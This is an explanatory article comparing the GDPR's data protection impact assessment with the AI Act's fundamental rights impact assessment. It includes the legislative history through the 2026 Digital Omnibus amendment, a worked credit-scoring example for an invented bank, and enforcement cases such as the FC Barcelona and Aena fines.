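# The GDPR data protection impact assessment as a model for the AI Act's fundamental rights impact assessment

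## What the two laws require, and what the second took from the first

An impact assessment is an organisation's written study of how a planned activity may affect people, made before the activity starts. European Union (EU) law requires one for personal data and another for artificial intelligence. The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) comes from Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679*), which has applied since May 2018. The fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) comes from Article 27 of the AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024 and amended in July 2026. The FRIA duty applies from 2 December 2027. By then organisations will have had more than nine years of practice with the DPIA, and many will have to carry out both assessments for the same system.

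### The data protection impact assessment

Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whom the GDPR calls the data subject. Processing is almost anything done with such data, from collecting to deleting them. The duty to carry out a DPIA falls on the controller, which is whoever decides why and how the data are processed. A hospital that keeps patient records is a controller, but a firm that only hosts those records on the hospital's instructions is not, so it owes no DPIA for them.

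A controller must make the assessment before processing begins, whenever the processing is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. It judges this for itself, looking at the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing, and the use of new technology weighs in favour of an assessment. In three cases Article 35(3) leaves no room for judgement:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, leading to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
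- large-scale processing of sensitive data, such as health data, or of data on criminal convictions;
- systematic, large-scale monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Each data protection authority, the independent national regulator for the GDPR, must also publish a list of operations that need a DPIA, and may publish one of those that do not. One assessment can cover several similar operations with similar risks.

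Article 35(7) sets four minimum contents:

- (a) a systematic description of the planned processing and its purposes;
- (b) an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
- (c) an assessment of the risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms;
- (d) the measures that the controller plans in order to address the risks and to demonstrate compliance.

Point (b) is the requirement that can rule out a project at the assessment stage. A controller with excellent security can still fail it if a less intrusive method would have served the same purpose.

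When carrying out a DPIA, the controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, the specialist adviser whom public bodies and some companies have to appoint. "Where appropriate" it must also seek the views of data subjects or their representatives, though it may protect commercial secrets, public interests and security in doing so. The controller has a good deal of discretion over when this is appropriate, but the word "shall" makes consultation mandatory when it is. Afterwards the controller must review, where necessary, whether it is processing data as the DPIA describes, at least when the risk changes.

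Article 36 adds a duty of prior consultation. The controller must consult the data protection authority before processing starts if the DPIA indicates that the processing would carry a high risk without mitigating measures. Data protection authorities read this as covering only cases where the residual risk, the risk left after the planned safeguards, is high. A literal reading would send nearly every DPIA to the regulator, since a likely high risk is the reason for making one. An authority that thinks the plan would break the GDPR has eight weeks, extendable by six, to give written advice, and can use its enforcement powers, up to a ban on the processing.

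### The fundamental rights impact assessment

The AI Act distinguishes the provider, who develops an AI system or has it developed and brings it to market under its own name, from the deployer, who uses the system professionally. Article 27 binds deployers because, according to Recital 93, they know the specific setting and the people in it, and so can spot risks that nobody foresaw during development.

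"High-risk" also means something different here. Under the GDPR it is a conclusion that the controller reaches about its own plans. Under the AI Act it is mostly a label that comes with the type of use. Annex III of the Act lists uses, such as credit scoring and recruitment, that generally make a system high-risk, and the FRIA duty attaches to systems on that list, except those for critical infrastructure. Even then only some deployers owe the assessment:

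- bodies governed by public law;
- private entities that provide public services, for example in education, healthcare or social housing;
- any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

Article 27 therefore does not apply to an ordinary private company that screens job applicants with AI, even though recruitment is on the Annex III list. The same company will very often have to carry out a DPIA.

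The EU has left the first three paragraphs of Article 27 as it adopted them in 2024. They appear, with the relevant recitals, in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment for High-Risk AI Systems*, a law firm's web page whose paragraphs 4 and 5 are now out of date. Paragraph 1 has six required contents, though some guides count seven:

- (a) a description of the deployer's own processes in which it will use the system, in line with the system's intended purpose;
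- (b) how long and how often it means to use the system;
- (c) the categories of people and groups whom the use is likely to affect in that specific context;
- (d) the specific risks of harm to those people and groups, in light of the information that the provider must supply;
- (e) how the deployer will put human oversight into practice, following the instructions for use;
- (f) what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its complaint mechanisms.

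Article 27 has no counterpart to the data protection officer's advice and does not require the deployer to consult the people concerned. Recital 96 states only that deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders", including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. A recital explains a law and helps courts interpret it, but creates no duty by itself.

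The obligation applies to the first use of the system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier FRIA or on an existing assessment by the provider. If the deployer considers during use that any of the six elements has changed or gone out of date, it must take steps to update the information. Once the FRIA is finished, the deployer must notify the market surveillance authority, the body that enforces the AI Act, of the results and submit a completed template. The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, must write that template. Deployers are exempt from notification only when an authority has allowed the system onto the market without the usual conformity check, for exceptional reasons such as public security.

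### What carried over, what fell away and what is new

| | DPIA (Articles 35 and 36 GDPR) | FRIA (Article 27 AI Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Processing of personal data that is likely to result in a high risk | First use of an Annex III high-risk system, critical infrastructure excepted |
| Duty-holder | Any controller, public or private | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers of credit-scoring and of life and health insurance systems |
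| People protected | Chiefly data subjects | People and groups whom the use is likely to affect, whether or not the system processes their data |
| Contents | Description and purposes; necessity and proportionality; risks; measures to address the risks | Processes; period and frequency; affected people and groups; risks of harm; human oversight; measures if the risks materialise |
| Consultation | Data protection officer's advice; views of data subjects "where appropriate" | No duty; recital 96 suggests involving stakeholders |
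| Regulator | Data protection authority, consulted before the start if residual risk stays high | Market surveillance authority, notified of the results in nearly every case |
| Publicity | No duty to publish | No duty in Article 27; public authorities must enter a summary in the EU database |

The publicity row draws on a different part of the AI Act, Article 49 and Annex VIII, which require public authorities to register their use of an Annex III system in an EU database, with a summary of the FRIA's findings and, if they made one, of the DPIA. The public can read the entries for most uses, but those for policing, migration and border control go into a closed section of the database, without the summaries. Neither law requires a private bank or insurer to publish anything.

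Both laws require the organisation that wants to go ahead to assess the risks to people itself, in advance and in writing, and to keep the assessment current. Both let it reuse work for similar cases, though the AI Act is looser because a deployer may also rely on someone else's assessment. The AI Act is also looser about updating. A controller must review its DPIA at least when the risk changes, which an outsider can check, while a deployer's duty to update depends on what the deployer "considers" to have changed.

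Article 27 omits three parts of the GDPR model: the express test of necessity and proportionality, the duty to seek the views of the people concerned, and prior consultation. A public authority can hardly avoid the first, since Article 52 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights only where they are necessary and proportionate. But points (a) to (f) don't require the deployer to write down its reasoning, so it can describe its processes, list the risks and set up a complaints desk without explaining why it needs the system. The notification that replaces prior consultation is wider in scope, because it applies however much risk remains. It is also weaker, because Article 27 sets no deadline for the authority to answer and never requires the deployer to wait for an answer.

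The AI Act adds human oversight, complaint arrangements, and the period and frequency of use as required headings, and it expressly refers to groups. Under the GDPR, the controller plans measures to address risks, which includes preventing them, whereas point (f) requires the deployer to set out what it will do once risks have materialised. Human oversight under point (e) provides some prevention, and the provider is responsible for much of the rest through its separate duties to manage risk in the system's design.

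### From the 2021 proposal to the 2026 amendment

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 did not require organisations that use AI to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. It relied instead on the DPIA, and users of high-risk systems were to draw on the provider's information when they carried one out.

The European Parliament added the new duty in the position it adopted in June 2023. Article 29a of that text applied to deployers of Annex III systems, again with critical infrastructure as the exception, so it would have covered the private employer in the recruitment example. Deployers other than small and medium-sized firms would have had to involve representatives of affected groups as far as possible, along with bodies such as equality authorities, and give them six weeks to respond. A deployer that could not find a plan to mitigate the risks would have had to refrain from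 using the system. After negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, the 2024 Act kept the duty only for the shorter list of deployers, moved stakeholder involvement into a recital and dropped the rule about refraining from use.

Article 27(4) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also linked the FRIA to the DPIA. If a DPIA already met any of the article's obligations, the FRIA "shall complement that data protection impact assessment". This left unclear what the deployer had to produce. The DPIA might be the main document, with the FRIA covering only what it lacked, or the deployer might have to write two full documents and keep them consistent.

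Before the Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, Germany's digital industry association, Bitkom, asked it in *Digital Omnibus Call for Evidence* to replace the FRIA with an "enhanced" DPIA. Bitkom argued that Article 27(4) already allowed for this and only needed to do so unconditionally. It also wanted to delete the AI Office's template and the notification duty, which has no general equivalent in the GDPR. In February 2026, the Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) asked the Commission to remove Article 27 altogether, arguing that the two assessments cover practically the same concerns.

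The complaint about duplication is partly right, because a bank that scores loan applicants with AI will describe much the same system and many of the same risks twice. But the legal requirements overlap less than the complaint suggests. Article 27 requires the FRIA to cover human oversight, complaint handling and how long the system will be in use, while a DPIA can satisfy every point of Article 35(7) without mentioning any of these. Both associations also described the FRIA as a duty of providers, when it falls on deployers.

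Neither request made it into the official negotiating positions, which appear side by side in the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a four-column working table dated 8 May 2026, the day after the negotiators reached their deal. The Commission and the Council had proposed no change to Article 27. Parliament had proposed that a deployer whose DPIA already met an obligation "shall" cross-refer to the relevant sections or copy the relevant parts into the FRIA. The deal made this optional by changing "shall" to "may", and added a matching sentence on the template.

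Parliament approved the deal on 16 June. The EU's Official Journal published it on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, and it entered into force three days later. Under the new Article 27(4), a deployer may refer to sections of its DPIA or include parts of it "when conducting the fundamental rights impact assessment". It may do the same with the separate DPIA that police and other law enforcement bodies make under Directive (EU) 2016/680. Article 27(5) still requires the AI Office to develop a questionnaire template, which so far is available only in draft. The template must now leave room for such references where relevant.

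None of the regulation's 47 recitals explains the change, so it has to be interpreted from the wording. In 2024 the FRIA complemented the DPIA. The new wording reverses that relationship by making the DPIA a source of material for the FRIA. The condition is unchanged, and deployers can reuse material only where the DPIA already meets an obligation under Article 27. It is hard to argue from this text that a DPIA can replace the FRIA, because the permission presupposes that the deployer is conducting a FRIA. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), from the European Center for Not-for-profit Law, reads the text the same way and notes that the centre had itself recommended cross-references. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the joint position of a network of digital rights groups and its partners, also welcomes the survival of the FRIA but raises the concern that deployers will treat the reference as a shortcut.

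Industry did get more time, though less than the 24 months it had asked for. Article 27 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The amending regulation moves the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, so guides that still give August 2026 are out of date. In recital 40, the European Union legislature justifies the change by citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

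Some systems will not have to comply by the new date. If a provider has put at least one unit of a given type and model on the market before 2 December 2027, later units fall under a grace period for as long as the design stays substantially the same. A bank that starts using a scoring system in 2028 may therefore have to carry out a DPIA but not a FRIA if the system has been on sale unchanged since 2026. Systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030.

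## Carrying out one assessment that serves both laws

This example uses an invented bank and invented figures to illustrate the procedure. The bank buys a credit-scoring system in March 2028 and expects 50,000 loan applications a year. The system calculates a score from an applicant's income, debts and payment record. The bank refuses applications below a cut-off, and its loan officers decide the borderline ones.

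The bank is both the controller and the deployer, so one team can gather the facts once and use them for both assessments. If two organisations held those roles, each would have to carry out its own assessment and would depend on the other for information.

### Step 1: Decide which duties apply

For the DPIA, the bank starts with the three mandatory cases in Article 35(3). Credit scoring falls under the first case, which covers automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects. The loan officers' involvement doesn't change this, because the provision doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

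For less obvious cases, the data protection authorities agreed nine criteria in guidelines of 2017:

- evaluation or scoring of people;
- automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects;
- systematic monitoring;
- sensitive or highly personal data;
- large-scale processing;
- matching or combining of datasets;
- data on vulnerable people;
- innovative use of technology;
- processing that keeps people from exercising a right or obtaining a service or contract.

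Processing that meets two of these criteria normally needs a DPIA. The bank meets at least four: it scores people, largely automates the decision, processes data on a large scale and may deny applicants a contract.

The bank also has to check its national authority's list of activities that require a DPIA. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (Pandit and Rintamäki, 2024) reports 94 distinct conditions that can make a DPIA necessary, drawn from the GDPR, the European guidelines and the lists of 30 national authorities. If a bank lends in several countries, the same activity may be on one country's list but not on another's.

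The two researchers, at Dublin City University, also compared these conditions with the 25 uses in Annex III. They concluded that 22 of the uses require a DPIA and that the other three may, depending on the circumstances. Deployers who owe a FRIA will therefore nearly always have a DPIA to draw on. But some deployers, such as a private employer that screens job applicants, can have a DPIA without owing a FRIA.

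Under Article 27, the hypothetical bank must carry out a FRIA because it scores the creditworthiness of individuals. It would not need one for a tool that scored only companies, or for one that detected financial fraud, which Annex III exempts.

The bank must also ask the provider when it first put this model on the market, since only the DPIA is due if the grace period applies. The bank should get the date in writing because it would struggle to verify it independently. In this case the provider launched the model in January 2028, so both duties apply.

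### Step 2: Get the facts from the provider

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider to supply instructions for use. These must cover the system's intended purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in which it could endanger fundamental rights, the human oversight arrangements and any changes planned in advance. A deployer that has to carry out a DPIA must use this information for it under Article 26(9), and must also use it to assess the risks in the FRIA. The deployer can therefore use one file of provider information for both assessments.

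The file may lack detail where the bank needs it most. A provider has to include information about the system's performance for specific groups and about the training data only "when appropriate". Pandit and Rintamäki list much more that a FRIA should draw on, including where the datasets came from, how they were labelled and why a particular performance measure was chosen. Much of this belongs in the technical documentation, which the provider keeps for the authorities and does not have to give to customers.

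The bank can obtain it by contract, and its bargaining position is strongest before it signs. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025), a submission from an Irish research centre, lists detailed procurement requirements among the possible results of a FRIA. The bank can only use a FRIA this way if it begins the assessment while it is still choosing a supplier. It could then make the purchase conditional on error rates for each relevant group and on notice of every change to the model.

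If the provider has no such figures, the bank can run the system on past applications without acting on the scores. The bank knows which borrowers repaid, but not whether the applicants it refused would have, so experienced loan officers would have to re-examine a sample of refusals. For a small group, the resulting estimate will be rough. The test uses personal data, so the DPIA has to cover it. If neither the provider nor a test can fill a gap, the bank should record the gap in the assessment and either limit the use of the system or buy another one.

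### Step 3: Sort what the DPIA already covers

Pandit and Rintamäki mapped Article 35(7) of the GDPR to Article 27(1) of the AI Act. They found that the two provisions overlap most on the description of the system and its purposes, partly on the risks, and much less on the safeguards, where the AI Act requires more. A similar mapping for the bank follows.

| Required FRIA content | In the bank's DPIA? | What the bank adds |
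|---|---|---|
| (a) Processes in which it will use the system | Already, if the DPIA describes the whole lending process | A check that the use matches the provider's intended purpose |
| (b) Period and frequency of use | Partly: how long it processes and stores the data | How long it will use the system, and how often |
| (c) Affected people and groups | Partly: applicants | Groups within the applicants, and people whom the system may exclude |
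| (d) Specific risks of harm | Partly: privacy, security and some effects of automated decisions | Risks to other rights, for each group |
| (e) Human oversight | New | Who can overrule a score, with what training and how much time |
| (f) Measures if risks materialise | New | Correction of wrong refusals, internal responsibility, complaints |

Pandit and Rintamäki recommend answering the check in row (a) with a plain yes or no and recording who answered and when. If the provider designed the system for credit cards and the bank wants to use it for mortgages, the answer is no, however good the description in the DPIA is.

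Some DPIA material has no matching heading in the FRIA, such as the legal basis for processing and the assessment of necessity and proportionality. Pandit and Rintamäki argue that necessity and proportionality are implicit in Article 27(1)(a), because a deployer has to relate its use of the system to the intended purpose. That reading stretches the provision, which only requires a description. The bank would still do well to refer in its FRIA to the necessity test in its DPIA, since a reader will want to know why the bank needs the system.

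The bank can finish the DPIA first and reuse it for the FRIA, or work on both together. Pandit and Rintamäki, writing before the 2026 amendment, consider either approach workable, and the new wording allows both. Working on both together is more practical for a new system, because facts gathered for the FRIA, such as how loan officers will use the score, also improve the DPIA.

Catalonia already has a form for carrying out both assessments together, the 64-page *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*. It opens with a shared description of the project, including a question on whether less intrusive methods would give the same results. The organisation then checks which assessments are required, before completing 40 pages for the DPIA, 18 of them on data security, and five for the FRIA. The page counts exaggerate the imbalance, because the organisation must repeat the FRIA tables for each right at stake.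 Still, a team that completes the form in order will spend a long time on security before it reaches discrimination.

### Step 4: Rate the risks, one right at a time

Both laws treat risk as a combination of the likelihood and severity of a harm. The result of the assessment depends on which harms the bank lists.

A DPIA confined to data security would cover unauthorised access to data, unwanted changes and loss. The bank would record that an intruder could steal applicants' income details, that this would be serious, and that encryption and access controls make it unlikely, so the residual risk is low. All of that could be correct, and the assessment would still miss every creditworthy applicant whom the bank rejects on the basis of secure, accurate data. Article 35 covers people's rights and freedoms in general, so a DPIA this narrow also falls short of the GDPR.

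Suppose that 5,000 of the 50,000 applicants have recently moved to the country. Their short local credit record lowers their score, even if they repaid loans elsewhere for years. The bank's test of the system gives these estimates:

| | Applicants | Wrongful refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arrivals | 5,000 | 500 | 10% |
| All others | 45,000 | 1,800 | 4% |
| Total | 50,000 | 2,300 | 4.6% |

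An assessor who saw only the 4.6% average would have no reason to suspect a problem with one group. If the recent arrivals had been wrongly refused at the same rate as other applicants, they would have had 200 wrongful refusals. The difference in treatment accounts for the other 300.

Article 27(1) requires the bank to identify such risks but prescribes no scale for rating them. The most developed method comes from Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he splits likelihood into probability (the chance that the harm occurs) and exposure (the share of the affected group it would reach). He splits severity into gravity (how serious the harm is) and effort (how hard it would be to overcome or reverse). The assessor rates each of the four from low to very high, then uses four-by-four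 tables to combine probability with exposure, gravity with effort, and finally likelihood with severity. The assessor repeats this for each right.

For the right to non-discrimination, the bank might rate probability as very high, because its test has already found the wrongful refusals. The exposure rating depends on which group the cases are measured against. The 500 cases are 1% of all applicants, which looks low, but 10% of the recent arrivals, which the bank might call medium. The 10% figure fits Mantelero's definition better.

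To rate gravity and effort, the bank has to know how a refusal affects people, including whether they can get a loan elsewhere and whether other lenders use the same system. Consumer and migrant organisations can help the bank find this out, and consulting them can also help fulfil the GDPR's duty to seek the views of data subjects or their representatives. If the bank rates both gravity and effort as high, and its tables also rate likelihood as high, the overall risk to the right to non-discrimination is high.

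Mantelero does not merge the ratings for different rights into a composite score. Suppose the bank rates the risk as low for privacy and for data protection, medium for consumer protection and high for non-discrimination. If the ratings are numbered from one to four, starting with low, they average 1.75, or roughly medium. Strong encryption, by lowering the privacy and data protection ratings, would then help to offset the high rating for discrimination, although it does nothing for a person wrongly refused a loan. Averaging is also doubtful because nobody has shown that the step from low to medium equals the step from medium to high.

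Pandit and Rintamäki mention a proposal by Inverardi and colleagues to calculate a FRIA score from survey answers and a quantitative matrix for each right. Such a score makes it easier to compare two products, or the same product before and after a change. But the bank can make those comparisons for each right separately, and in the example the error rates are more informative than any score would be.

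The same approach has reached two public bodies. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a May 2026 note for the European Commission's research ethics team, offers it to applicants for EU research funding. The note "does not constitute official EU guidance", and a bank has no duty to follow it. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), a trade news report, explains that the method rates each right on four levels and does not reduce the ratings to a number. An annex to the note lists credit scoring among the uses that can affect consumer protection. The note also concludes, from an analysis of DPIA practice, that organisations pay limited attention to rights other than data protection, and that data protection categories obscure the reasoning about those rights.

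The other body is the Catalan Data Protection Authority, which presented its FRIA model in January 2025 with four real cases. On 7 October 2026 it published free software based on the model. According to *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026), the user describes the system, selects the rights at stake, gives each right four ratings and adds safeguards, and the software then recalculates the residual risk. It runs on the user's own computer and exports a report. The authority warns that the results depend on what the organisation enters.

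Mantelero led the working group behind the Catalan model, so the paper, the note and the software do not independently confirm one another. The method also leaves a good deal to judgement. Two careful assessors could disagree on whether 10% is a low or a medium exposure, and that disagreement would affect the result they get from the tables. The bank should therefore record the figures and reasons behind each level so that a regulator can check them.

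### Step 5: Choose safeguards, decide, notify and keep watch

The bank can reduce the wrongful refusals by accepting credit records and bank statements from other countries, and by having a loan officer review every refusal of a recent arrival. The officer should judge the file before seeing the score, since people tend to defer to a number they have already seen. Complaint handling is also necessary, but it helps only those who suspect a mistake and have the time to pursue it.

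Suppose a second test finds that the bank wrongly refuses 5% of recent arrivals, or 250 people a year. The bank can now rate exposure as low, and its tables might lower the risk to non-discrimination to medium. The safeguards have halved the number of wrongful refusals in this group, but the average rate for all applicants has fallen only from 4.6% to 4.1%.

The bank then has to decide whether a medium risk is acceptable, which no table can determine. Besides procurement requirements, the *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two responses to an unacceptable residual risk: halting the intended use, and consulting further with lawyers and affected people to find a remedy. The bank might start with small loans for six months and require an officer's agreement before refusing anyone in the group. If the risk stayed high, the bank would have to consult the data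 protection authority before processing the data. Only the DPIA triggers that duty, so the bank should copy a high rating from the FRIA into the DPIA whenever the harm comes from processing personal data. Otherwise it could report a high risk to one regulator and a low risk to the other.

Once the FRIA is complete, the bank submits the filled-out template to the market surveillance authority, which for a bank is normally the national financial supervisor. The bank keeps the DPIA on file for the data protection authority.

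The bank should also fix in advance which events will trigger an update. These could include:

- a new version of the model or a new source of data;
- use of the system for another kind of loan;
- a quarterly check in which the error rate for any group exceeds one and a half times the rate for the rest;
- a marked rise in successful complaints;
- a cut in the number of loan officers who review refusals.

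Each of these changes should prompt a review of both documents, because a new data source that changes the error rates, for example, will usually change the description in the DPIA too.

### The AI Office's draft template

By 2028 the bank should be using an official template to write its FRIA. The AI Office published a draft on 16 November 2026, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the draft's questions follow the order of Article 27(1). Deployers will have to use the final version to prepare and notify their assessments, and the Commission plans to turn it into an automated tool on its AI Act information platform. The Catalan software can still help with the ratings, but the bank would have to transfer the results to the template.

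A common form would address a problem already seen under the GDPR. The *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* notes that national authorities suggest and accept different DPIA formats, and warns that similar differences for the FRIA would make it harder to build protections into products sold across the EU. For deployers who want more explanation than a questionnaire gives, ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights' *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* divides the work into five phases and includes its own questionnaire. It is mainly for public authorities, but other organisations can use it.

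A draft explanatory notice accompanies the template. The European Commission gives three examples of what the notice covers: which deployers must carry out a FRIA, when they must do so, and how this duty relates to the provider's duties. The link with the DPIA is not among these examples, although the amended Article 27(5) requires the template to leave room for references to a DPIA. How much work the bank saves depends largely on how these references work in practice. A bare reference to "DPIA, section 3" would save the bank some copying, but the financial supervisor would then also need the DPIA to understand the FRIA. Copying the relevant passages gives the supervisor a complete document, but the bank then has to keep two texts consistent.

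The public can comment on the draft until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to test it on one of their own systems and asked them to volunteer by 4 December 2026. If too many volunteer, the Office will select a balanced range of uses, organisations and member states. Deployers with a finished DPIA would be especially useful testers because they can find out how much of it they can reuse in the form.

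## How data protection assessments go wrong, and what regulators do about it

Organisations keep most DPIAs internal, so nobody knows what share of them are adequate. The evidence comes mainly from assessments that a regulator or court examined after a complaint. It is useful for identifying the kinds of faults that occur, but a poor guide to how common they are.

### Assessments written to fit a decision

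In March 2023 the football club FC Barcelona asked its roughly 143,000 members to renew their entries in the membership register. To renew online, members had to scan an identity document and take a selfie while moving their head, following arrows on the screen. Software from Veridas turned both pictures into biometric vectors, strings of numbers that describe a face, and compared them. On 21 April a member complained to the Spanish data protection authority that nobody could finish the online process without giving facial data. Two more complaints followed, and the club suspended the face comparison.

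The club did have an assessment. According to the trade news site PPC Land, the club had worked through three levels of screening questions before the launch and concluded that comparing faces posed no significant risk. The authority still fined it €500,000, in a decision that the sports law publication Iusport dates to 18 December 2025.

Much of the problem was in the section on proportionality. It assumed that the club would use facial comparison and judged proportionality on that basis, which the authority considered circular. An alternative existed, because some members renewed their entries in person at the club's offices. The authority concluded that the club's documents could not count as DPIAs "by merely having the formal content provided for in the GDPR".

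The club argued that the authority's guidance at the time was more lenient on biometric data used to confirm an identity than on data used to find out who someone is. The authority dropped a separate charge about sensitive data but held that the duty to carry out a DPIA did not depend on that distinction. The fine was 5% of the €10 million maximum. The authority counted 124,864 people affected, and gave the club credit for its non-profit status, suspending the process and cooperating. It also treated the breach as negligent, not deliberate.

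A reviewer can detect this fault by checking whether the assessment names at least one less intrusive way of doing the job and explains why it would not work. The reviewer can also check the dates, since a DPIA finished after the organisation signed the supplier's contract had little chance of affecting the choice of supplier. Nobody knows how often this happens, but the practitioner Deirdre Kilroy, quoted in the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR remains ‘fundamental’ to AI regulation*, gave her impression that organisations sometimes carry out DPIAs "almost as a matter of rote".

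### Risks rated low without reasons

FC Barcelona's assessment covered 17 categories of risk and rated 14 of them low and three negligible. The authority found that these ratings gave too little weight to how sensitive biometric data are. They did so because the assessment's list of data included names, identity numbers and an "image (photograph)", but not the biometric data that the software extracted from the image. The club had in effect rated the risks of collecting photographs. People cannot replace their faces as they can a leaked password, so the omission changed the severity of nearly every risk the club rated.

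A much more careful assessment can also fail, as a British case shows. South Wales Police used live facial recognition, which scans the faces of passers-by and compares them with a watchlist. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident whom the cameras had probably scanned, took the force to court. The force's DPIA discussed privacy at some length, and the High Court found it adequate in 2019. The Court of Appeal disagreed in August 2020. It held that the rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras, so the interference with privacy had no proper legal basis. The force had assumed in the DPIA that it did have one, and so had neither assessed the risks of this discretion nor planned measures against them.

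The Court of Appeal also found that the force had never properly checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had declined to disclose its training data, citing commercial confidentiality. The court based its finding on British equality law, not the DPIA rules, but a FRIA is supposed to identify this kind of harm.

Two courts read the same DPIA and reached opposite conclusions, which suggests that quality is hard to judge from the document alone. Some checks are still easy. The reviewer can compare the DPIA's list of data with the data the system processes according to the supplier's manual. The reviewer can also ask the organisation which figure or fact would have made each risk rating higher. If the organisation has no answer, the rating is a guess. Reading the risks with the project's name covered up helps show whether they are specific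 to the project, since an entry such as "Unauthorised access: low" would fit a payroll system as well as a facial recognition system.

### Few outsiders see the document

Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, used facial recognition for access control and boarding at Barcelona, Madrid, Menorca and other airports between 2019 and 2024. Passengers registered their faces at kiosks. In 2022 a privacy group, Fundación Eticas, asked to see the impact assessment and had to take the matter to Spain's transparency council, which upheld the request on 13 April 2023 (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, 2023). According to a related decision, Aena argued that the assessment contained know-how belonging to it and its partner companies, and that releasing the assessment would harm their commercial interests (Consejo de Transparencia y Buen Gobierno, 2023).

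By the time of the ruling, the group and a passenger had already complained to the data protection authority. In November 2025 the authority fined Aena for breaching Article 35. According to the law firm CMS, the DPIA had failed to show that the processing was necessary and proportionate, and the fine was the largest the Spanish authority had imposed. The official gazette, the BOE (2026), lists the fine as €10,043,002, though PPC Land reported €1.8 million. The gazette's figure is above the GDPR's fixed limit of €10 million for this kind of breach, so the authority must have used the alternative limit, which is a percentage of turnover. The authority also suspended the processing of biometric data until Aena had carried out a proper DPIA, which may matter more to a company of this size than the fine.

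Aena (2025) replied that the authority had punished it for the alleged breach of a formal obligation, called the fine disproportionate and said it would go to court. But an airport that cannot show why it needs passengers' faces when boarding passes already work has a substantive problem, not just a formal one. A court could still reduce or annul the fine.

Aena had consulted the authority in advance, as PPC Land notes, so prior consultation does not amount to clearance. Many controllers never consult at all, because the duty to do so depends on the residual risk, which they rate themselves. FC Barcelona rated every risk low or negligible and so avoided a consultation. An organisation that underestimates its risks avoids the check that could have corrected the estimate, and the regulator hears of the project only if somebody complains. In both Spanish cases, about 32 months passed between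 the first complaint and the decision.

A DPIA that has had critical readers usually records what the data protection officer advised, what the people consulted objected to and what the organisation changed as a result. If it records none of this, and the decision not to consult the authority rests only on the author's own risk ratings, probably nobody outside the project has challenged it.

### Supervision before launch

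Regulators can also get involved before anyone has complained. Many large technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, which makes the Irish Data Protection Commission their lead regulator. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers its contact with them over AI from 2021 to 2025. In that time the Commission dealt with about 180 AI products and services, from companies such as Google, Meta, OpenAI and TikTok, and read thousands of pages of risk assessments and other documents. The report describes this supervision as voluntary, separate from formal inquiries, and intended to influence a product's design before any processing starts.

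The Data Protection Commission (2026) says that most of these contacts ended in recommendations, but that it is ready to intervene urgently where a company has not dealt with the risks. Transparency was a recurring weakness and came up in 72% of the supervision unit's decisions (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). Some companies had reasons for saying little, for example that criminals could evade a fraud detection system if they knew how it worked. The regulator also criticised notices that were hard to find or that described features people do not use.

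The 72% figure measures how well companies inform people, and only indirectly how well they assess risks. The 180 products are also not a random sample, because they come from companies large enough to have a regular relationship with the regulator. The Irish record does show that a regulator can read assessments in advance and get companies to make changes. The Data Protection Commission credits this contact with significant improvements in companies' legal grounds for using data, their transparency, the amount of data they use and their protection of children. The changes can be modest. When the regulator raised concerns about a chatbot run by the online marketplace Etsy, the company added a link to its help centre and a statement on how long it keeps data.

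This work takes a lot of staff time. The law firm Arthur Cox counts 1,222 supervision engagements in 2025, of which 498 concerned multinational technology companies, with 43% begun by the companies themselves. In Linkomies's *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*, a deputy commissioner said that AI accounted for a quarter of all contact with controllers, and generative AI for 79% of that quarter.

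The United Kingdom's regulator examined a similar product only after its release. Snap released its chatbot My AI to all Snapchat users in April 2023. In October, the Information Commissioner's Office issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap had not adequately assessed the risks, particularly to children. Snap rewrote and improved its DPIA, and the regulator closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or an order. By then, millions of people had used the chatbot.

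### A common template

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's data protection authorities agree common guidance, adopted a draft DPIA template on 14 April 2026. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) explains that predefined fields should prompt complete and structured answers, and a separate document explains the key concepts in simple language. Controllers do not have to use the template and may keep their own method for analysing risk. Public consultation ran until 9 June. The EDPB (2026) planned to finalise the template afterwards and then have each national authority either adopt it as its only template or align its own form with it.

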